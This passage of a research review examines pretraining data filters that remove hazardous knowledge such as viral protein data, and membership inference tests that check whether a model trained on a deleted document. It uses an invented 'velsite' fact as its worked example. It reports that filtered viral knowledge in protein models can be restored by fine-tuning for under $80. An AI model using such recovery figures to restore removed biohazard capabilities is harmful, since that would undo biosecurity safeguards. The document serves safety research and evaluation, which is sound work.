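3. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
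4. Uncertain or unlabelled text can change the whole network.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

This can work even when labels are missing, because the reserved part soon becomes the best place in the network for processing the subject. Training on unlabelled Spanish text then mostly changes that part too. In one run, the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, or 20 percent of the total. After the researchers zeroed the reserved part, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million missed tokens.

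Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Here the filters missed some biology naturally, because articles about medicine or chemistry contain some. A narrow filter removed only biology articles, and a broad one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The broad filter removed more of the model's knowledge of biology but did more damage to its knowledge of related subjects. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and damaged related knowledge less than the broad one, although it made general training about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

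No experiment here establishes how much missed text is generally enough to restore a capability, but the Wikipedia experiment gives a sense of scale. After training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens for the narrow filter and 92 million for the broad one, compared with 13 million for a model that had learned biology and then undergone unlearning. Biology articles made up about 137 million tokens of the original data, so recovery took more than half as much biology text as the narrow filter had removed. If a filter missed only a few percent of the biology text, that text would therefore probably not restore the full capability.

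These figures measure how well a tiny model predicts biology text on average, so they don't show that a small miss rate is safe. A model could regain one dangerous fact long before it recovered the whole subject. Text scattered through pretraining may also affect a model differently from text concentrated in a fine-tuning run at the end.

### Filtering at different model sizes

Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models will need more accurate filters. They cite research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. By analogy, a fixed number of missed documents might be enough to teach a large model something hazardous, even if they make up a tiny share of its data.

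*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, reports more optimistic results from removing individual tokens about an unwanted subject instead of whole documents. A token filter could delete the velsite sentence from a long page about geology and keep the rest, whereas a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page. For the same reduction in unwanted capability, filtering tokens did less damage to other abilities than filtering documents. It also worked with imperfect labels and became more effective as the models grew. In the largest models, of about 1.8 billion parameters, reaching a given level on the filtered subject took about 7,000 times as much training compute as without the filter.

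Filtering can become more effective with scale even while larger filtered models know more about the hazardous topic. This is because researchers usually measure effectiveness as the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered model of the same size, and that gap can widen while both models' scores rise. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of hazardous knowledge has to look at the filtered model's own score.

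Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (October 2026) showed both trends in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, on data with viral proteins removed. They then compared these with unfiltered models at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

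One test scored how well the models ranked mutations by their measured effects. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the right order and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's average score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, so the filtered model fell further behind. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the score by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged on other proteins.

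The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. At the largest model size, performance clearly declined for only one viral family, the retroviruses, and barely changed for two others. Among the viral families with enough test data, retroviruses also accounted for about 78 percent of the total loss in the models' ability to fill in hidden amino acids. A filter can therefore look effective on average while barely reducing the particular knowledge that worries the developer.

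### The cost of recovering the lost ability

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kinds of proteins they had removed, and measured how much computation it took to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives this computation in exaFLOPs. One exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The figures for hidden amino acids are for proteins from bacterial and unclassified viruses.

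| Model size (parameters) | Filling in hidden amino acids | Predicting mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

Even the most expensive recovery would cost less than $80 in rented computing time. Larger models learned more from each fine-tuning step, but they had more to recover, so they needed more training overall.

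Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable, while O'Brien and colleagues call it a tamper-resistant safeguard. They disagree mostly because they judge filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with safeguards that an attacker can remove even more cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues considered the absolute cost of recovering the filtered knowledge, and estimated that one of O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning runs would cost only about $50.

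The difficulty of reversing the filter also depends on the type of model. An attacker could easily find data for a protein model, because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases. For a language model, the attacker might have to collect or write suitable text, and neither cost estimate includes that work.

A smaller conflict concerns model size. Larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover the ability to fill in hidden amino acids. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Rathi and Radford found otherwise in text models. Proteins and text may really differ here, or the conflict may come from the training schedule, since Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens.

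### When the test decides the answer

Whether a model's filter appears to have worked can depend on the test used. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to Evo 2, a model trained on genome sequences. Evo 2's developers had excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi.

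Wei and colleagues ranked mutations in human viruses by the probabilities that Evo 2 gave them, and the average correlation with the measured effects was only 0.034. By this test, the model contained almost no knowledge of what the mutations do. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a mutation's effect from the model's internal state, without changing Evo 2. The probe reached correlations of 0.151 to 0.159, about as high as those of an ESM-2 model whose training data had included such viruses. They conclude that useful knowledge was present in Evo 2 despite the filter.

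The comparison with ESM-2 makes this result look stronger than it is, because the probe was trained on 5,600 mutations with known effects, while the researchers scored ESM-2 without any such examples. A fairer comparison is their control, which used the same method on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on genome sequences. Evo 2's best correlation was 52.8 percent higher than Llama's, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. Roughly two-thirds of the probe's score could therefore have come from the labelled examples, and only the remaining third from what Evo 2 had learned about genomes.

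That remainder still matters because the filter did not keep it out. It may come from general patterns in genomes that also apply to viruses. If so, we couldn't expect a filter that removed only viruses to eliminate it. Wei and colleagues caution that the correlations are modest and don't show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat.

Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered protein models to measure how filtering changed their internal state. They trained a probe on that state to predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the probe's precision by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model. Filtering therefore affected the model's internal state as well as its direct predictions, though this doesn't show how much Evo 2 lost through filtering.

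### How broad does the filter need to be?

The biological experiments also show how much a model can learn from closely related material. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses while holding back one species, and the model quickly learned to predict that species from others in the same genus, the next larger biological group. When they held back a whole genus, the model improved much less. Its predictions improved by about 20 percent after far more training in one case and did not improve significantly in the other.

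Maiwald and colleagues found that the damage from a narrow filter was mostly limited to the viral families it removed. This differs from the easy transfer between species, probably because the filter removed broader groups. Different families can have much less in common than species in one genus, which are often very similar.

Broader filters remove more knowledge, but with diminishing returns. In the protein models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11 percent of the training entries and the broadest removed 4.8 percent, about 42 times as many. Yet the broadest filter increased loss on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much as the narrowest did. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. But on Wikipedia, where biology overlaps with medicine and chemistry, Shilov and colleagues' broad filter noticeably reduced performance on the related subjects.

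## Why can a membership test flag a document that was never used?

Suppose a developer deletes the page containing "Velsite turns blue when it is heated to 412 degrees" but misses several near-copies. The model learns the wording from those, so its loss on the original sentence is low. A tester who can't see the training data then wrongly concludes that the developer trained on the deleted page.

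### Overlap between used and unused texts

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five membership scores on Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. They took members from The Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, so that both came from the same sources. No score had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub, even on the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

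One explanation is that a model that sees each text about once, among billions of others, retains little of it. The other is that parts of unused texts appear in the training data anyway. To measure this overlap, the researchers calculated what share of each unused text's 7-grams, or runs of seven words, appeared somewhere in the training data. The velsite sentence has four 7-grams. If the training data contained only "Velsite turns blue when it is heated to a temperature of 412 degrees", it would include two of the four, an overlap of 50 percent.

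The Pile's creators had already removed test documents that duplicated training documents, but the remaining test documents still shared a lot of wording with the training data. The table gives the average overlap and the AUC of plain loss for the 12-billion-parameter model, first with ordinary non-members and then with only non-members whose overlap was at most 20 percent.

| Source | Average 7-gram overlap of non-members | AUC, ordinary non-members | AUC, low-overlap non-members |
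|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| arXiv papers | 39.3% | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| PubMed Central papers | 41.0% | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| GitHub code | 76.9% | 0.678 | 0.878 |

The test worked much better when the non-members had little in common with the training data. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, since GitHub had both the most overlap and the highest AUC. Choosing non-members for low overlap also makes them unusual, so part of the improvement may come from detecting unusual text. Duan and colleagues therefore advise against building benchmarks this way.

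Some earlier studies had unintentionally made a similar choice by using texts published after a model's training cut-off as non-members, and they reported AUCs above 0.7. When Duan and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards, which had an average overlap of only 13.9 percent, the best AUC rose to 0.796. A threshold set on such articles partly separates old text from new. It could therefore perform well in validation but wrongly flag a deleted document that shares much of its wording with the remaining pages.

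Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests on machine learning models often flag unused samples that closely resemble a used one. They imagined an investigator who presents a membership test in court as proof that a company trained on sensitive data. The company could undermine this evidence by showing that the test also flags similar records absent from the training data. In their view, the tests could identify a group of similar samples that the model had memorized, but not which of them the developer had used.

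### Four possible histories of one text

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu and colleagues (not the team that ran the retraining experiments) controlled both causes of a low loss. They varied whether the training data contained the exact text and, separately, whether it contained any near-duplicates of that text. This gives four "worlds", each written as H followed by two digits. The first digit is 1 if the data contains the exact text, and the second is 1 if it contains at least one non-identical near-duplicate.

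The last column gives invented average losses on the velsite sentence.

| World | Exact text in the data? | Near-copies in the data? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₀₀ | No | No | 3.0 |
| H₁₀ | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| H₀₁ | No | Yes | 2.4 |
| H₁₁ | Yes | Yes | 2.3 |

An ordinary membership experiment compares H₁₀ with H₀₀, neither of which includes near-copies. A tester investigating a deleted document may instead face H₀₁, where the document was left out but near-copies remained. In this example, several near-copies together lower the loss more than one exact copy of the sentence does, so the deleted page looks more like training data than a page the developer used.

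Comparing H₀₁ with H₀₀ shows whether near-copies leave a detectable trace on their own, and comparing H₁₁ with H₀₁ shows whether the exact text adds anything once the model has trained on its near-copies.

### What a 1 percent error rate covers

Liu and colleagues mainly used the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced to make tests more reliable when false accusations must be rare. The tester trains many similar models, called shadow models, some with the text and some without. This gives two distributions of scores, and the tester calculates how much more probable the real model's score is under the first than under the second:

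p(score | text used) / p(score | text not used)

LiRA accounts for some texts being easy for any model to predict. But the tester must also choose the rest of the shadow models' training data. If that data contains no near-copies of the document, the two distributions come from H₁₀ and H₀₀.

Suppose the losses in each velsite world follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The real model trained on near-copies of the page but not on the page itself, and has a loss of 2.4. Under the distributions for H₁₀ and H₀₀, that loss is about 40 million times more probable if the developer used the page than if they didn't. This ratio is misleading despite its size, because neither hypothesis includes training on near-copies.

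Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, point out that a tester can't bound the false-positive rate without knowing how the score behaves when the developer did not use the text. Liu and colleagues add that "did not use the text" covers two different situations, and they state the consequence as a proposition. Let A be the set of scores that the test flags, and let P₀₀(A) and P₀₁(A) be the chances of a flag in H₀₀ and H₀₁. The worst-case false-positive rate is then

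max{P₀₀(A), P₀₁(A)}

A tester who sets the threshold using H₀₀ controls only P₀₀(A), and P₀₁(A) can be as high as 100 percent. If a share π of the unused documents have near-copies in the training data, the false-positive rate in practice is

(1 − π) · P₀₀(A) + π · P₀₁(A)

Suppose 30 percent of the unused documents have near-copies, and the test flags 99.7 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is 0.3 × 99.7% + 0.7 × 1%, or about 31 percent. If only 3 percent had near-copies, the rate would still be about 4 percent, four times the intended 1 percent.

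The mathematics applies to any membership score, but it doesn't establish that near-copies cause many false flags in practice, because P₀₁(A) could be close to P₀₀(A). Liu and colleagues therefore measured the effect.

### The experiment on news articles

Their main experiment used CC-News, a collection of news articles in which many sites carry the same story. They split the articles into 256-token passages, removed exact duplicates and used MinHash to find passages with similar wording. They then selected 200 passages with natural near-copies and 100 control passages without any. The closest near-copies usually had a Jaccard similarity, calculated on runs of five tokens, of at least 0.5 to the selected passage, with a median of 0.89.

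They then fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B in 128 separate runs, half of which included the near-copies. In every run, they decided at random whether to include each selected passage, and the model saw each one at most once. Pythia might already have trained on some of these articles, but this would affect the included and excluded passages equally.

When the fine-tuning data contained no near-copies, LiRA could tell almost perfectly whether it included a particular passage. The researchers then applied the same thresholds to models that had trained on near-copies of a passage but not on the passage itself. They used both per-target thresholds, set from each passage's own score distributions, and a pooled threshold, which is a single cut-off for all passages. The table shows how often the test wrongly flagged the excluded passages.

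| Type of threshold | Passages tested | Intended rate of 1% | Intended rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-target | With near-copies | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Pooled | With near-copies | 61% | 88% |
| Pooled | Controls without near-copies | About 0% | 1.2% |

The low rates for the controls show that the thresholds were sound and that the near-copies caused the false flags. The more precise method did worse because a pooled threshold has to allow for passages that are easy to predict. Near-copies can make a difficult passage much more predictable without pushing it past the pooled threshold, but they will push it past its own.

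The positive likelihood ratio, the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, measures how much a flag should change the tester's belief that a passage was used. With per-target thresholds set for an intended false-positive rate of 1 percent, the ratio was about 62 without near-copies and 1 with them. A ratio of 1 means the test flags used and unused passages equally often, so a flag is no evidence of whether the developer used the exact passage.

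The researchers repeated the experiment on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 56 passages that had near-copies and 32 that did not. They fine-tuned 96 copies of GPT-2. At an intended false-positive rate of 1 percent, near-copies raised the actual rate from 1.4 to 81 percent, while the rate for the controls was 1.9 percent. The near-copies were less similar here than in CC-News, with a median Jaccard similarity of 0.60. False-positive rates ranged from about 28 to 85 percent across different retraining setups.

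### Other scores and cleaner data

A different score might respond less to near-copies, so Liu and colleagues tried several on CC-News. The results below all use pooled thresholds with an intended false-positive rate of 5 percent. The loss figure differs from the earlier 88 percent because it comes from a repeat of the experiment.

| Score | What it measures | False-positive rate with near-copies |
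|---|---|---|
| Loss | How well the model predicts the passage | 98% |
| Min-K% | The same, using only the 20 percent of tokens the model found least probable | 97% |
| Min-K%++ | A version that adjusts each token's probability for the model's other predictions at that position | 82% |
| EZ-MIA | How fine-tuning changed the probability of tokens the model still gets wrong | 63% |
| Neighbourhood comparison | The loss on the passage compared with the loss on eight paraphrases of it | 58% |

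*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes EZ-MIA, a membership test based on the observation that training raises the probability of the correct token even where the model still prefers a wrong one. Training on a near-copy of a document can also raise the probabilities of the document's tokens, because the near-copy contains most of the same tokens in the same order.

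The neighbourhood comparison tests whether the model predicts a passage's wording better than paraphrases of it. This seems better suited to the problem, but it removes only part of the effect of near-copies, because they share the passage's wording and the paraphrases do not. It also made the exact passage harder to detect. When near-copies were in the data, the AUC for detecting whether the exact passage was there too fell from 0.90 with plain loss to 0.58 with the neighbourhood comparison.

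The problem also appeared in another model, Qwen3.5-2B, which the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. For passages whose closest near-copies had a similarity below 0.8, the false-positive rate was 37 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

Cleaning the data more thoroughly did not solve the problem either. The researchers removed the families whose closest near-copies had a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more, a common cut-off for deduplication, and fine-tuned the models again, but less similar near-copies remained. The pooled test was set to flag 5 percent of unused passages. It flagged 92 percent of those whose closest near-copies had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99 percent of those at 0.7 to 0.8.

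The researchers deleted the closest near-copies of some passages, but the test still flagged 66 to 71 percent of those passages because some less similar copies remained in the training data. A developer who deletes a hazardous document and every page above a similarity threshold could get the same kind of false flag.

### Which altered copies cause false flags?

To test whether shared meaning alone could cause false flags, Liu and colleagues replaced the natural near-copies in CC-News with paraphrases. They had a language model reword each passage while preserving its facts, then kept the eight versions that shared the fewest five-word runs with the original, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.01. After training on these paraphrases, the test falsely flagged 10 percent of the unused passages, compared with 88 percent for natural near-copies under the same kind of pooled threshold. The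 10 percent rate is still twice the intended 5 percent, but the drop suggests that shared wording caused most of the original false flags.

Paraphrases had a larger effect when the model trained more heavily. In an experiment on AG News, a collection of short news texts, GPT-2 trained on the data several times. The loss on the original text then predicted whether the model had trained on its paraphrases, with an AUC of 0.89.

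Duan and colleagues had found that altered copies could have the opposite effect. They took texts from The Pile's training set and replaced 1, 10 or 25 tokens with random ones. The altered texts were not in the training data but near-copies of them were, so this is another case of H₀₁. The loss test flagged none of the altered texts, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 10 percent of ordinary unused texts. When they replaced 5 percent of the tokens with plausible alternatives, the same threshold flagged about 2.5 percent of the texts.

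The two sets of results are compatible, because a random token makes a text harder to predict. Suppose the original token had a loss of 3 and its replacement has a probability of one in a million, which gives it a loss of 13.8. In a text of 200 tokens, that one change raises the average loss by 0.054. In the OLMo 2 experiment, one exposure to a document lowered its average loss by only about 0.022, so a single random token can raise the loss by more than training on the rest of the text lowers it. The news articles that Liu and colleagues tested were ordinary prose without random tokens, and fine-tuning gave the model a much stronger memory of their near-copies.

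A tester who checks a method only on randomly damaged copies could conclude that near-copies rarely cause false flags. Natural variants, such as two newspapers' edits of the same report, are a more realistic test.

### Why the exact text still leaves a trace

The exact text is still detectable in principle despite near-copies. Liu and colleagues compared all four worlds for language models and for classifiers, which assign each input to a category. The table gives pooled AUCs.

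| Model and data | Exact text alone | Near-copies alone | Exact text added to near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, CC-News | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Language model, AG News | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Text classifier, AG News | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The two AG News rows provide the clearest comparison. Both use GPT-2 with the same texts and paraphrases, and differ only in the task. The exact text left an obvious trace when GPT-2 predicted the next token, even after the model had trained on its paraphrases, but almost none when GPT-2 classified the text.

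A classifier only has to learn the right category, so once it has trained on several near-copies with the same label, it classifies the original correctly and confidently. Training on the original as well changes the classifier very little, because the adjustments shrink as the prediction approaches certainty.

A language model has to predict every token in order, which leaves more room for improvement. After training on the near-copies, it may still give "heated" and "warmed" similar probabilities as the next word in the velsite sentence, and training on the exact sentence raises the probability of the word it uses. Training on the exact text also leaves a trace in words that are the same in every version. In a WikiText-103 experiment, researchers trained a model on either eight or nine exact copies of a passage. They could usually detect the ninth copy, which lowered the loss fairly evenly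 across the passage. Each repetition apparently makes the whole sequence a little more probable.

### Why a stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem

With the velsite losses, a threshold strict enough to allow for near-copies would miss most of the exact texts, although an AUC of 0.75 suggests that it could still detect some. To flag no more than 5 percent of cases in H₀₁, where the average loss is 2.4, the tester would have to require a loss below about 2.24. That threshold would detect the exact sentence in about 26 percent of cases when near-copies were also in the data, but in only 0.4 percent when the exact sentence was there by itself.

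On CC-News, a pooled threshold intended to give a 5 percent false-positive rate without near-copies gave an 88 percent rate when near-copies were present. A stricter threshold lowered the rate to 5 percent but also removed most of the correct flags.

| Passages the model trained on | Flagged with the original threshold | Flagged with the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies only | 88% | 5% |
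| Exact passage only | 34% | 0% |
| Exact passage and near-copies | 99% | 17% |

A more elaborate test had the same trade-off. It combined two scores and used the score distributions for all four worlds, which a real tester would not have. Its AUC for detecting the exact passage was still only 0.74.

A tester who knows which near-copies are in the data can make the test more accurate by including them in the shadow models' training data. Liu and colleagues examined how many near-copies the tester needs to know in another CC-News run, where fine-tuning had left a stronger trace of the exact passage. They gave the tester between one and all eight of each passage's near-copies and set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

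| Near-copies known to the tester | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 70% | 99% |
| 2 of 8 | 19% | 84% |
| 4 of 8 | 6% | 56% |
| 8 of 8 | 5% | 50% |

A tester who knew half of the family could bring the false-positive rate close to its target, and one who knew all of it could still detect half of the used passages. But an outsider has no list of the near-copies in a private training set. When a document was excluded for safety, the developer may not have a list either, because it would presumably have removed any near-copies it knew about along with the original.

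### How far the results apply to full pretraining

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models on CC-News, WikiText-103 and AG News instead of pretraining new ones. Besides the selected passages and their near-copies, the CC-News training data contained only about 6,000 background passages. Eight versions of one story can affect a model much more in a dataset this small than in trillions of tokens of pretraining data.

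The training method also affects how many training texts a membership test detects. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a set of news articles and applied the test EZ-MIA at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It detected 82.6 percent of the training texts after full fine-tuning but only 1.5 percent after fine-tuning with LoRA.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) provide a better guide to pretraining in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models from scratch on web text to apply LiRA properly. After one pass over a dataset of typical size for the model, the AUC was below 0.7 at every model size they tested and 0.553 for the largest model, which had about 1 billion parameters. If training on the exact text makes so little difference, a few near-copies are unlikely to cause false flags at a rate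 near 99.7 percent.

The OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues roughly measured the effect of a near-copy late in large-scale training. They added papers extracted from LaTeX, the format many scientists write in, to the training data, and also measured the model's loss on the same papers extracted from PDF files. The loss improved about 35 percent as much on the PDF version as on the LaTeX version. This estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval: 10 to 53 percent), and the researchers call it exploratory.

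The effect of exact copies also grew almost in proportion to their number. With eight copies of a paper in the data, a comparison with the twin model detected 79 percent of the members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If a near-copy has about a third of the effect of an exact one, and if their effects add up in the same way, about 23 near-copies would have the effect of eight exact ones. A popular news story could easily have that many, while a rare technical document might have none.

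Another part of their experiment suggests that large-scale training can also leave a trace of an exact text in a language model. They inserted edited versions of Wikipedia pages whose originals were already in the training data, so the comparison was between H₁₁ and H₀₁. Using the twin model, which an outsider would not have, they could identify the inserted pages with an AUC of 0.950. The twin had also trained on the original pages, so the effect of the originals cancelled out.

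Near-copies can also distort research on memorization. Researchers often study memorization by counting the exact copies of a passage in a large dataset. *The mosaic memory of large language models* notes that this can overestimate the effect of exact copies, because near-copies may have caused some of the memorization. The number of near-copies varies greatly between passages, so researchers can't correct for them with a single adjustment.

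The 99.7 percent figure is therefore best read as an example of how badly a test can fail when a model strongly remembers its training text. The proposition doesn't depend on the size of the model or the kind of training. At pretraining scale, a tester would have to measure the error rate in H₀₁ rather than assume it matches the rate in H₀₀.

### Reporting exposure to the family

Liu and colleagues recommend that testers say in advance whether the test concerns an exact text or its near-duplicate family, measure the scores in all four worlds, and publish the true-positive and false-positive rates for each. If a tester can't rule out near-copies, or if near-copies alone push the score past the threshold, the tester should not give a verdict on whether the model trained on the exact text. The tester can still report that the model probably trained on the text or something very close to it.

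To settle whether a developer used a particular document, they recommend looking at evidence outside the model, such as the training data, signed lists of its contents, or access logs.

The family-level claim has much stronger support. On CC-News, the score separated models trained on near-copies from other models with an AUC of 0.98. Suppose a tester applied the velsite test, with the error rates from the earlier example, to 1,000 deleted documents, 300 of which had near-copies in the data. The test would flag about 306 documents. Every flag would be wrong about the exact document, but about 299 would correctly indicate that near-copies remained.

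On WikiText-103, a family-level test with an intended false-positive rate of 5 percent detected 88 percent of the families in the training data but also flagged 11 percent of those that were absent. If only 100 of 10,000 deleted documents had near-copies, that test would correctly flag 88 of them and wrongly flag about 1,090 others. Banaei and colleagues found that training on other documents from the same field can also raise a text's score, so the tester needs unused texts from that field for comparison.

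A developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge may find a family-level flag more useful than a result for one document, because it gives them a reason to search the training data for versions the filter missed. They still have to read what the search finds, since a near-copy with the wrong temperature could also have caused the flag.

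## Why can a membership test miss knowledge the model has learned?

Near-copies of a removed page raise its membership score because they share its wording. Pages that give the velsite temperature in other words can teach the model the same fact while barely changing the score. A tester might then correctly report that the developer probably did not train on the removed page, even though the model answers "412 degrees" when asked for the temperature.

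### Why learning a fact barely changes the score

Most membership scores start from the model's loss on a text, averaged over all its tokens, and a fact may affect only one or two of those. Suppose the removed page has 500 tokens and gives the temperature once, and learning the fact from paraphrases lowers the loss on 412 from 6.9 to 0.7, as in the earlier example. If nothing else changes, the average loss on the page falls by

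(6.9 − 0.7) / 500 ≈ 0.012

In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the measured effect of a single pass of training on a document varied between pairs of documents with a standard deviation of 0.031. The model could learn to answer the question about the temperature correctly, and the change in the score would still be too small to distinguish from that variation.

Paraphrases can also make a membership test less likely to flag the removed page. Training on "Warm a piece of velsite and its colour changes to blue at 412 degrees" may lead the model to assign more probability to "warm" and "changes" in sentences about velsite, leaving slightly less for "heated" and "turns", the words on the removed page.

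A tester could score only the sentence that gives the temperature. That sentence has ten tokens, so the same improvement would lower its average loss by 0.62, which is much easier to notice. But this tester must already know which fact matters, and could ask the model for the temperature instead.

Comparing the model with a reference model can hide knowledge completely. If the reference model trained on the same paraphrases, it has also learned the temperature, so the difference between the two models' losses on that token is close to zero. This is useful in a membership test, which is meant to isolate the effect of one document from that of all the others. But it also means that a better membership test can be worse at detecting knowledge that came from other documents.

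### Testing models trained on paraphrases

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) trained models on paraphrases and then ran membership tests on the original texts. They had in mind a copyright dispute in which a developer rewords a protected text before training on it and the owner can examine only the finished model.

Researchers had three language models reword documents from five sources, including Wikipedia, Hacker News and medical papers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B for three passes over either the originals or one of the reworded versions. They used full fine-tuning for some copies and LoRA, a lighter method, for others.

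The researchers tried nine membership tests on the original wording. One used only a text's vocabulary, without querying the model. It performed close to chance, so the used and unused documents did not differ in any obvious way. The table shows results for two of the other eight tests, averaged over the five sources. The ratio test compares the model's loss with that of OpenLLaMA-7B, a separate model without the fine-tuning.

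| Fine-tuning data | Loss: AUC | Loss: flagged at 1% false positives | Ratio: AUC | Ratio: flagged at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, originals | 0.67 | 3.3% | 0.88 | 17% |
| LoRA, paraphrases | 0.57 | 1.7% | 0.71 | 6% |
| Full, originals | 1.00 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Full, paraphrases | 0.89 | 27% | 0.98 | 86% |
| Full, originals without names, numbers and dates | 0.99 | 88% | 1.00 | 99% |

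After light training on paraphrases, the loss test flagged only 1.7 percent of the originals, barely more than the 1 percent it would flag by mistake. Full fine-tuning made the originals much easier to detect, and the ratio test flagged 86 percent of them. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that the tests stayed well above chance here, but argue that paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable.

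The ratio test probably did so well because its reference model had not trained on the paraphrases, so anything that fine-tuning taught the target model could contribute to the difference between the two models. Some of the trace may also come from headings, citations and similar parts, which the paraphrases kept unchanged. In the four-world experiment on news articles, where the paraphrases shared almost no five-word runs with the originals, the test flagged only 10 percent of the originals.

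For the version in the last row, the researchers deleted names, numbers and dates but kept the original wording around them. The loss test flagged 88 percent of these documents, compared with 27 percent when the model had trained on paraphrases that kept the facts. So the test could be more likely to flag the velsite page for a model that never trained on the number 412 than for one that learned the number from a paraphrase.

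The researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-6.9B and found the same pattern, although the ratio test flagged 62 percent of the originals after full fine-tuning on paraphrases, compared with 86 percent in the first experiment. Pythia had already trained on the documents once, because they come from The Pile, but the tests performed close to chance before fine-tuning.

An earlier method called SOFT, which paraphrases only part of the training data, had seemed to reduce membership tests to chance. Ertan and colleagues attribute this result to an error in SOFT's published code, which ran the tests on the original pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned one. With the error corrected, the eight tests flagged an average of about 85 percent of the documents used in full fine-tuning.

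They propose that a score A should count as robust only if rewording a text without changing its meaning hardly affects the score. For any such rewording T, and some small ε, this requires

|A(x) − A(T(x))| < ε

A score that met this standard would be useful for finding content. But it would be almost the same for the velsite page and its paraphrases, so a tester couldn't also determine from it which of them the developer had used.

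### Did those models keep the knowledge?

Ertan and colleagues say that the models trained on paraphrases retained the underlying knowledge, but their evidence is weak. They had a language model write 325 questions based on the training documents for each source. Three other models, or in one case the same model, then graded the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100.

Some questions were about specific findings or claims. Many others were about more general things, such as a document's field or type, or required the model to continue a passage in the right style. The instructions for writing the questions also discouraged questions that relied on names or exact constants, which would probably exclude a question about 412 degrees.

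The researchers report an average score of 47.8 before fine-tuning, although their figures for the individual sources average 46.7. LoRA fine-tuning raised the score to 49.5 with the original documents, 52.8 with paraphrases, and 49.1 with paraphrases that left out names, numbers and dates. Three passes over the originals therefore added only 2 or 3 points, and training on paraphrases without much of the factual detail gave about the same score. A good test of factual knowledge should have shown larger differences. The higher score with full paraphrases may mean that varied wording helps a model give better general answers, as the researchers suggest, but it doesn't show that the model learned particular facts.

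Experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu and Li, which tested models on invented facts, give better evidence that paraphrases teach facts. Together with the low membership scores after LoRA fine-tuning, those results make it plausible that a model could have learned a fact while membership tests on the removed document stay near chance. Ertan and colleagues did not measure both the model's knowledge of a fact and the membership score for that fact in the same model, so their experiment can't show how often this happens.

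### How much trace does the exact document leave?

A membership test can also give a low score to a document that the developer used. The OLMo 2 study is the best evidence of how often this happens in large-scale training, although it did not test knowledge.

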